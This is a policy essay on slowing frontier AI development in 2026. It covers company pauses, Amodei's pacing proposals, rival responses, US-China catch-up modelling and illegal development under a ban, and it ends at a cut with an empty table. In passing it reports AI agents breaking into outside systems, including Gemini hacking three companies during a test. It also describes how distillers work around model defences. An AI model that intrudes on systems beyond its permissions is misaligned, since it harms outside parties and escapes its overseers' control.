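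Rivals that released models during OpenAI's pause were not necessarily exploiting it. Frontier models take months to build, so most of these models would probably have come out anyway. OpenAI had also launched a new model, GPT-6 Sol, minutes after Opus 5.5, so customers had something new to buy from it. Showing that a rival gained from the pause would require evidence that customers, investors or engineers left OpenAI because of it.

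### A letter from the staff

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that AI may soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It adds that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

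The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down, but it does not ask anyone to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that so many people could sign because they did not have to agree on how bad the danger was or that the time to slow down had come. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist and Khan point out that the letter still makes three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response.

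The signatures are good evidence that many people at competing companies share the fear, but much weaker evidence that any company would act on it, because signing requires nothing of an employer. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the company could slow down, perhaps together with other developers, but that some of those developers might not agree. Ghaffary and Metz, in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*, also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

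### Amodei's two essays

Amodei (2026) went further the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement). The second is that the attack on Hugging Face suggested to him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI, but he argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

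He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. The second is legally difficult without government support, partly because of antitrust law.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, all expressed support. Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one company's restraint spreading to a competitor, and it fits what Amodei calls a "race to the top". Amodei says in his November essay that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Those companies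 then become more interested in the practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor bargain because it encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy Anthropic's precautions, which he considers badly inadequate. He praises the promise to admit evaluators but says the companies have not fully kept it because they want to protect their intellectual property. A rival quickly copied the commitment, but it did not require either company to slow down.

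Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes a law based on five principles. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* describe most of the details:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block their release, training or internal use.
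3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to that of employees.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A significantly more capable model could not help to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

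He wants states to be free to go further than the federal law, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The worry is that companies would satisfy such rules only on paper. Mowshowitz supports risk assessments but does not see how to write the requirement so that a determined company could not game it.

### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic immediately adopted a weaker version of the fourth principle. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

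Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety and security are not good enough by then. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems and to build restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

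Most of the evidence about how much the delay sets Anthropic back comes from the company itself, as with OpenAI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays". He calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up about half of it.

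Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, less than two weeks after they began trading. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, but the rise is poor evidence that restraint costs a company nothing. As Freedom Bunker notes, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus in late October, so investors knew about much of the delay before they bought the shares. The price had also fallen below its initial level the week before, so some of the rise may have been a recovery.

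The prospectus described the delay as a way to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters). This suggests that Anthropic had ordinary commercial reasons for at least part of the delay, because a stolen model would help its competitors. The description also leads some critics to suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and presented this as restraint. The prospectus does not show that, since better protection of the weights is also one of the purposes Amodei gives.

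Earlier, in April, Anthropic had also withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Amodei says Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back the Mythos models. That would be a larger sacrifice than the six weeks, but it is his own estimate.

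It is too early to say whether a rival will exploit the new delay, which lasts until January at the earliest. Anthropic released two models on 9 November, before the delay began. "We called for pacing, not pausing," its head of product management for research told CNBC.

### How the other companies responded

OpenAI published a statement within hours of Amodei's second essay. The company proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and these limits would change as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The test for the first threshold would be mainly whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI said shared standards are needed so that more cautious companies do not lose out, but it did not adopt a waiting period like Anthropic's.

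OpenAI published figures that competitors might find useful, showing its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It proposes perplexity as part of a common yardstick, which could help each company see whether the others were slowing down. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, that makes pacing easier to sustain. But 凤凰网 reports that Pachocki concedes perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not fully capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also measured it on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check the figures. 凤凰网 also says the plan lacks detail and gives government no role.

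Google kept releasing Gemini models through October and November, although Hassabis had supported the September essay and had said in January that he would favour a pause if everyone joined. Favouring a joint pause while continuing to release models is consistent behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a stag hunt where the players trust each other too little to cooperate.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown and told companies to police themselves without seeking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. In September, ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that he gave that delay as an example. In his view, a company that finds a problem should fix it before release, and no other company needs to slow down.

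### Washington and Beijing

Amodei's principles have no force unless Congress passes a law. In September, President Trump, who could veto such a law, dismissed the idea of slowing down, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, argued that if Amodei really believes frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Trump did reach an agreement with Anthropic and other leading companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but it leaves the companies to police themselves.

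Trump's slogan describes the most dangerous kind of race in the models above, in which a small lead decides everything. OpenAI, by contrast, wants a market "in which many companies can succeed" and rejects a race with a single winner. If OpenAI is right about the market, a company that falls a few weeks behind loses some sales but stays in business.

A congressional report in November urged the United States to build its own open-weight AI models to compete with China. American companies have come to rely on Chinese ones, which can be up to 30 times cheaper. Amodei's proposed law would bind only American developers, but he argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, including export controls on chips.

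Amodei's September plan asked for cooperation with China on safety while keeping the export controls, a combination that makes it unattractive in Beijing. Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help them deal with an accident, but neither government could use it to check whether the other is slowing down.

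### How much competition explains

Rodriguez argues that competition defeats voluntary restraint, because a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. The best evidence for this is the gap between the 14 days Anthropic agrees to wait on its own and the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require of it and its American competitors. The company presumably sees the same danger in both cases, so the gap suggests that it will wait between a sixth and a quarter as long alone as it would if its competitors had to wait too. This estimate is rough, because Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and may have set the legal figure high to leave room for bargaining.

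Competition did not prevent restraint altogether, though. Each of OpenAI's pauses followed a security failure, perhaps because a company whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers if it carries on. Askell and colleagues explained the caution of drug companies in the same way. But incidents do not reliably lead to a pause. According to KTVU, Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed this in September only after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. Google began releasing the Gemini 4 models about a month later.

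Olle Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic's restraint is too small to matter. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, would bring AI to the point where the company could no longer stop it. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days per generation would add up to 84 days. The legal minimum Amodei proposes, 60 to 90 days per generation, would add up to 360 to 540 days. Amodei's target in September was an extra year or two, so by his standard the proposed law might just be enough and the voluntary wait falls far short. Both totals probably overstate the delay, because Anthropic can keep using its older models for research during each wait.

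The six-week delay also looks small compared with the recent acceleration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. A company working at double speed could stop completely for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 21 months at the old speed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic faces growing criticism from AI safety advocates, whom it once counted among its closest allies.

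Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay the destruction, whatever others do. The argument is strong if stopping would cause a delay, which depends on how soon another company could take Anthropic's place. None of the pauses of 2026 was long enough to show how soon that would happen.

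Competition may not be the only obstacle to restraint. Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, and presumes that he would not. Only one of Amodei's three stated reasons for rejecting a pause is about rivals, which supports that guess. If Mowshowitz is right, a law that bound every competitor might lengthen Anthropic's wait from two weeks to several months, but Anthropic would still not want to stop.

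## What a rival country gains when the leader slows down

Amodei's proposed law would bind only American developers, so how much it would disadvantage the United States depends on how fast Chinese developers would advance without them. Chinese companies make some of their progress by copying American models and methods, and they would gradually run out of things to copy if American developers stopped. Their progress would therefore slow, whereas many people expect China to continue at its present speed and soon take the lead.

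### Own research and copying

The economist Li Gan models this in *Agreements Have a Clock*. He measures capability on a scale that starts at 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and ends at 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If *L* is the leader's capability, *B* the follower's and *t* the number of months since the start, the follower's monthly progress is

*a*₀ × e^(γ*t*) × φ(*B*)/φ(0) + *d* × max(*L* − *B*, 0)

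The first term is the follower's own research. It starts from a basic speed *a*₀ and grows at a rate γ as the country adds computing capacity. It also grows with φ, the productivity of research, because better AI systems help build their successors. The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge, methods and models from the leader. Each month it closes a fraction *d* of the gap between the two countries, and it stops once the follower catches up. Diffusion is faster when the follower is further behind, because there are more discoveries to copy.

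A simpler version shows how much this matters. Suppose the leader halts and the follower's own research adds a constant amount *a* each month. The gap *G* then shrinks by *a* + *dG* a month, and the follower catches up after

(1/*d*) × ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) months.

In Gan's scenario, the gap starts at 0.0585. The follower's own research closes about 0.00141 of it a month, and diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap a month. At first, diffusion contributes 0.0062 a month, more than four times as much as the follower's own research. At that initial speed the follower would catch up in 7.7 months, but diffusion slows as the gap closes, so the formula gives about 16 months. The follower closes 58 per cent of the gap in the first six months and 88 per cent in the first year. Without diffusion, it would need about 41 months. Gan's full model, in which the follower's research speeds up over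 time, gives 12 months.

These numbers come from judgements, not measurements. Gan chose *a* and *d* to reproduce two judgements in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, that the lead is four to eight months and that catching up takes about a year, so the 12 months is an input. The share of the follower's progress that comes from copying, initially 81 per cent, follows from the same judgements. In the constant-speed version, with the same catch-up time, that share would be 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead. The scenario also starts at a level of AI that members of the AI Futures Project expect, in their median forecasts, between 2027 and 2030.

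A follower that overtakes a halted leader no longer has anyone to copy. In one of Gan's examples, the leader waits for 36 months while the follower races and passes it after a year. Once the leader restarts, the leader still reaches the end of the capability scale first, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's at the same date and level of capability. The follower is therefore ahead for at least two years, but not permanently. Those years could still be decisive if the follower found a way to use its advantage, for instance militarily.

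### How far behind China is

The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two kinds of lag: how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability, and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present capability. Most published figures measure the first. A government considering a pause needs the second, which is a forecast and much less certain.

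Epoch AI, a research group, compares models on an index that combines many tests. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap may be narrowing. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

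Estimates for a single model can also differ. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, says its Kimi K3 is comparable to the best American models. Chris McGuire notes in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that a joint American and British government assessment put the model about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months since January 2026, but this compares open and closed models, not countries.

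Epoch dates each model by its public release. An analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk argues that this understates the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Its author adds two months to the lead to account for this, based on a personal estimate.

### What copying is worth

The same ChinaTalk analysis addresses how far behind China would be if it could not follow the United States so closely, relying mainly on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, which starts from the gap in compute. The top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capability has grown with compute, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute then estimates that distillation shortens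 that lead by about 6.5 months, based partly on distillation experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek ran with its R1 model. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the lag that Epoch observes, which gives the estimate some support, though evidence on distillation is scarce.

ChinaTalk suspects that copying is worth more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of what it calls "drafting", a term for how cyclists save energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese companies can also adopt methods that American companies have shown to work, and wait a few months to buy specialised training data at a much lower price. They can pick up ideas from blog posts and conversations, or steal them.

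But if the true lead is nine months and copying cuts it by more than 6.5 months, China would be over 15 months behind without copying. The difference in compute wouldn't fully explain that gap, so American companies would need some other advantage, such as better researchers. The analysis says they probably have the best talent, but its main estimate of China's lag without copying is a more cautious 13 to 14 months.

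The best-documented part of this is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. CNAS (2026) explains that a developer can target particular skills by choosing which prompts to send the stronger model. The developer needs little compute of its own because the stronger model's owner has already paid for the expensive training. Anthropic disclosed in February that Chinese companies had distilled its models through 16 million exchanges, of which about 13 million came from MiniMax and focused on coding. In September it reported 151 million exchanges by Alibaba.

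American companies have begun to defend themselves, mainly by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect distillers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90 to 99 per cent less data. ChinaTalk doubts that these defences will be enough. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning helps least with coding agents, because the customer has to see the code and the actions. Since anyone can check code by running it, a developer can train on those actions without knowing the reasoning.

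Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks people greatly overrate distillation. He accepts that training on frontier models' outputs is an efficient way to get a new reasoning model started, but he denies that these outputs are the main source of Chinese progress or that Chinese companies would slow down substantially without them. War on the Rocks is more cautious, saying that distillation's share would be complex to work out.

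The disagreement matters for a pause because, if Chinese companies do most of their own research, they will keep most of their present speed after the United States stops. Gan tests this by varying how much of the follower's initial progress comes from copying, while keeping its six-month lag and initial speed the same. The follower catches a halted leader in 12 months if copying supplies 81 per cent of that progress, in 7.6 months if it supplies 41 per cent, and in six months if it supplies none. (The figure of 41 months above is for a follower that depends on copying and suddenly loses access to it.) So if Beren is right, China could catch up with a paused United States in about half the time the AI Futures Project expects.

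Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways companies with little compute can keep up: innovating faster than their rivals, replicating their rivals' innovations, and training on their rivals' outputs. Only faster innovation gives them a chance of overtaking, although catching up by the other two makes a later leap ahead easier. Chinese companies have made important discoveries, especially about efficiency, but ChinaTalk argues there is little reason to expect companies with less compute to innovate faster, since they can run fewer experiments.

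### Why estimates of the compute advantage differ

Estimates of how much more AI compute the United States has than China run from 3.5 to 1 up to 100 to 1, mainly because they count different things:

- **Production.** The Institute for Progress, or IFP, puts the American advantage in producing AI computing power at 50 to 100 times.
- **Access.** IFP puts the advantage in compute that each country can actually use at only about ten times. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, says nine. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also says ten, counting total operations.
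- **Leading companies as a group.** This is the ratio of 16 to 1 behind the 13-month estimate.
- **One company against another.** Parrack gives a leading American company about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart.

The American advantage in access to chips is smaller than the advantage in production because China also uses chips made elsewhere. IFP lists approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that may make chips for Chinese front companies, and rented cloud computing. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Leaving out rented chips would therefore make Chinese companies look weaker than they are. The ratio between an American company and a Chinese one is smaller still, presumably because more large companies share the American total.

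RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that China can train competitive models despite having much less compute overall, because it can give a few important projects what they need. The shortage instead limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can deploy them. The compute available to the largest projects is therefore the right comparison for predicting who will have the best model, while national totals are better for predicting who can run the most AI across the economy and the armed forces.

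In Gan's main scenario, the follower's own research equals what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would produce. This is equivalent to a compute advantage of almost 60 to 1, well above any of the estimates of access to compute. The table shows the results of Gan's equations for the smaller ratios, with the same six-month lag and initial speed. It assumes that both countries use their compute equally well and that the follower, like a leader at full speed, uses half of its compute for research.

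| Leader's compute advantage | Time to catch a halted leader | Share of compute the leader must spend on research to stay ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 58 to 1 (Gan's scenario) | 12 months | 0.9% |
| 16 to 1 | about 9.5 months | 3% |
| 3.5 to 1 | about 7 months | 14% |

On these assumptions, if the United States halted development, China would catch up in seven to ten months, sooner than the AI Futures Project thinks. But Chinese companies may get less out of each chip, in which case catching up would take longer. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs.

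### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research does. In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, the gap then settles at (leader's speed − *a*) / *d*. But if the leader is slower than the follower was initially, the gap shrinks to that level. The leader then has less time to respond to any later surprise, even if the follower never overtakes it.

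ChinaTalk examines two forms of slowdown. The first limits what companies can use for development, such as compute or AI systems that automate research. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would then lose a sizeable part of its lead, but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. By the Institute for Progress's figures, a 16-fold compute advantage, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead. Halving American research compute would therefore shorten the lead by a little over three months, or by less if Chinese companies had correspondingly less to copy.

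This reasoning works better for moderate limits than for strict ones. In the AI Futures Project's example, minimum shares for customers and safety leave 5 per cent of a company's compute for building stronger models, compared with 50 per cent at full speed in Gan's model. By the same arithmetic, this tenfold cut would use up almost 11 of the 13 months. The table also suggests that 5 per cent is enough to stay ahead at 16 to 1 but not at 3.5 to 1.

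ChinaTalk's second scenario is a release delay. Suppose drafting gives China six months of progress, and American companies hold back each finished model for an extra six months. Chinese companies would then miss about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries' best models may hardly change. The American lead might even grow, since American companies would keep developing models internally. This assumes that Chinese companies learn mainly from released models. The delay would slow them much less if Beren is right, and hardly at all if they can steal unreleased models.

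The AI Futures Project agrees that slowing AI development in the United States would slow China too, and adds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to become dominant. But unless China also regulates, a US slowdown provides a year or so of extra time at most. The group thinks an international agreement could provide years or even decades.

Parrack goes further and argues that pacing might cost the United States no speed at all. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that a steadier pace might have avoided. He also thinks the real American advantage is in compute, where he sees a multi-year lead, rather than in research, where the lead is a few months. Because research is hard to divide among more machines, he estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes it only about 1.9 times as fast. This is close to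 the square root of 3.5, and Gan's model also takes the square root of research compute. An American company could still match a Chinese one's speed with less than a third of its own compute and spend the rest on safety, security and customers.

Parrack says the United States could run about nine times as much AI as China even if the two countries' systems were equally capable. If China put half its compute into research and an American company matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for deployment. This is a good reason to doubt that China would gain enormously just by catching up. The US advantage in compute is less reassuring if China gets ahead, because many copies of a weaker system may not make up for one that is much better at, say, finding flaws in software.

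### How the lead could disappear

These arguments all assume that the lead would shrink gradually during a pause, but a rival could erase it at once by stealing the leader's model weights. IFP says that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal the weights of American models, and that AI companies cannot stop them. As long as this is true, Parrack argues, the American lead is "functionally illusory."

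The risk of theft is a poor reason to race, because racing would give the thief a more dangerous model to steal. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while rushing to improve security could leave the United States further ahead once AI reaches superhuman levels. That only works if companies spend the time on security. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Better protection of models and methods could therefore delay a rival about as much as a fairly severe shortage of chips.

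The compute advantage depends on export controls that China partly evades. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and that smuggling and weak enforcement are only part of the reason. IFP is more optimistic. It thinks tighter controls could raise the American advantage to well over 100 times and, together with measures against distillation, might extend the lead to more than two years in the best case. But its estimate that stopping distillation would gain about seven months comes from the American industry, which would benefit from the protection. Anthropic, which also competes with Chinese companies, describes a possible 2028 in which the United States leaves the loopholes open and Chinese firms quickly catch up.

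China could also pool the chips it has. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals of compute matter less than whether China can gather enough for one company to match the Americans. It estimates that China has enough chips to match a leading American training run, which uses about 100,000, and possibly to keep up as clusters grow to between 300,000 and 500,000. If current trends continue, training one frontier model would take millions of chips by 2030, which would be much harder for China.

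The danger from China pooling its companies' chips is probably greatest in the next few years, which is also when most proposals would slow American companies down. American companies compete with one another and could not easily pool their own chips in response. A limit that kept a single American company ahead of a single Chinese one might not keep it ahead of a Chinese national project.

Unreleased models also make the American lead harder to measure. At present they probably add to it, for the reason ChinaTalk gives. But a Chinese national project might keep its models secret. An American government that judged its lead by public releases could then fall behind without noticing and keep its slowdown in place, even though it had planned to speed up again in such an emergency.

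### When caution at home raises the global risk

A leader that slows down may fall behind, and a follower that keeps racing can also cause a catastrophe. Gan finds that some rules that make the leader safer make the follower more likely to cause one. In his scenario, the follower's safety research advances half as fast as the leader's at full speed. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent.

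If one ignores the follower, a cap on the leader's monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. When the follower is racing, the cap raises the global risk to 97 per cent. A rule that lets the leader use only older models for research lowers the risk from the leader's AI to 68 per cent but raises the global risk to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader mainly in the late stages, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to come close. Two countries then run extremely dangerous systems at once.

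Other rules do much better. Fixing the leader's research share at 5 per cent and its safety share at 25 per cent spreads the delay over the whole period and lowers the global risk to 41 per cent. A 12-month pause in which the leader continues safety research lowers it to 29 per cent. If the leader spends the same 12 months serving customers and does no safety research, the risk is 71 per cent and the follower overtakes it. When the leader slows down and how it uses the time may therefore matter more than how long the slowdown lasts.

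These results depend on the follower's research being weak, as it is in Gan's scenario, and on the assumption that the first country to reach the end of the scale removes the danger posed by the other, for example by defensive action. If the follower's development stays dangerous until it reaches the end itself, the risk from racing is 99 per cent, and the 12-month pause with safety research reduces it only to 94 per cent. In that case one country can do little alone to reduce the risk, however large its lead.

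### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei wrote in September that the size of the American lead limits how much democracies can slow down, so they should keep that lead as large as possible. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down. Nobody gave her a clear answer. She infers from American policy that the answer is "the larger, the better", and argues that a country that thinks this way will never feel far enough ahead to slow down.

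Qian blames a bundle of beliefs about Chinese strengths that survives every measurement of the gap. People who accept that Chinese models are behind still worry that China will win through its researchers, electricity or data. She thinks none of these would matter much during a slowdown:

- Of 100 leading Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies offer roughly an eighth of the pay and have less compute for experiments.
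- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace missing chips.
- Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content. Companies in both countries therefore train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet, and recent progress depends more on specialised data, which Chinese companies still buy from others.

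Her argument is persuasive against anyone who asks for a bigger lead without naming a figure, but it doesn't show that the present lead is big enough. A government could answer her question by deciding how long a slowdown it wants, then requiring a catch-up time at least as long as the slowdown plus the time it would need to notice a surprise and restart. On the estimates above, the United States might keep its lead through a complete halt of several months, but not one of several years. Because the catch-up time is so uncertain, though, a cautious official can always ask for a larger margin, roughly as Qian predicts.

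*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the *Global Times*, cites several Chinese commentators who say that the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse both aim to preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, says the American companies are nervous because Chinese models are improving fast, and that each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Citing Stanford's *AI Index*, the article adds that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed to 2.7 per cent. This figure does not show how many months China would need to catch up.

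Ma also predicted that no company would slow down, but pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic have partly disproved this. His suspicion still has some basis, because Amodei wants action against distillation as well as export controls. If Chinese leaders share Ma's view, they are less likely to respond to American restraint with their own and more likely to keep racing, like the follower in Gan's model.

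## What small illegal developers could do under a ban

A criminal group or small company in a country that enforces a ban has to hide its work and fund it without state money, whereas a state that refuses to join the ban can build data centres openly. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argues that limits on development would still leave the most powerful models to people rich enough to train them or unscrupulous enough to steal them. He estimated that training one cost about $100 million, which any large company could afford. He also thought limits on computing power were impossible to enforce, because volunteers could pool their home computers.

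Howard was criticizing licensing, which lets a few companies keep building stronger models that others will want to steal. Under a ban that stops those companies too, thieves could take only models that already exist. Illegal developers would have to build anything better themselves, so the claim depends largely on what they can afford to build.

### How a ban changes a market

A ban makes a product more expensive to supply, because sellers have to hide and can't rely on banks, courts or advertising, and it adds the risk of punishment, but it rarely abolishes the market. How much trade survives depends on how badly customers want the product, how easily sellers can hide it and how much it costs to start a business.

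Suppose a seller spends *C*, earns *R* if the police don't notice, and has a probability *p* of losing that income and paying a penalty *F*. Breaking the law pays if

*R* > (*C* + *pF*) / (1 − *p*).

A bootlegger who buys a $1,000 still and faces a 10 per cent chance of arrest and a $5,000 fine needs to earn only about $1,670 to break even. If the still cost $1 million, he would need about $1.1 million, and most bootleggers would never start.

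### What happened to drinking under Prohibition

The United States banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Illegal sellers kept no public accounts, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. They found that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then climbed within several years to 60 or 70 per cent. Drinking hardly changed immediately after repeal, and only later returned to roughly its level before the ban.

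Americans were therefore drinking about a third less even after bootleggers had spent years organizing. But if the ban had still been reducing drinking at the end, we would expect drinking to have jumped after repeal. Changed habits or the poverty of the Depression may explain part of the drop.

In a later paper, *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) gave the law less credit, concluding that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He suggests this may be because demand responded little to price, the ban made alcohol more attractive, or prices rose little since bootleggers could cheaply evade taxes and regulations. He finds some support for the last explanation.

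Deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease caused by heavy drinking, suggest that Prohibition had a moderate effect. *The Epidemiology of Alcoholic Liver Disease* describes a steep fall in deaths when Prohibition began and a rise after it ended. However, some of the decline came before 1920, and in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, Dills and Miron (2003) attribute a reduction of only 10 to 20 per cent to the constitutional ban. They also found that state bans had made little difference. A plausible reason is that drinkers in dry states could often buy alcohol from wet ones.

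Prohibition also changed what people drank. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, a libertarian critique, reports that the price of beer rose by more than 700 per cent and the price of spirits by 270 per cent. A barrel of beer is harder to hide than the same amount of alcohol in whiskey bottles, so suppliers switched to spirits.

Illegal AI would probably shift in the same way, towards whatever is easiest to hide. A finished model fits on a few disks, so it is easier to hide than a bulky training cluster.

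The comparison with Prohibition is less useful for predicting how much illegal AI there would be. Alcohol is easier to make than AI, since anyone with sugar and yeast can do it. Drinkers also had no legal substitute, while most proposed AI bans would let people keep using today's systems. Both differences favour an AI ban. But a bootlegger has to make every bottle he sells, whereas an illegal developer can train a model once and copy it almost for free. Prohibition did some good by cutting drinking by a third, but an AI ban might do very little even if it stopped two-thirds of the attempts to build a catastrophically dangerous AI.

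### Training, adapting and running a model

An illegal developer could train a frontier model from scratch, adapt an existing open-weight model, or run one as it is. *The Closing Window* estimates that training may take 10,000 to 100,000 graphics chips, while running the same model takes only a few.

This rough cost estimate assumes, for illustration, that an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed, and costs $2 an hour to rent. The adaptation in the table trains an existing model on another 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), using six operations per parameter per token. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the size the investor Tunguz gives for the open-weight Kimi K3.

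| Activity | Operations | Hardware | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
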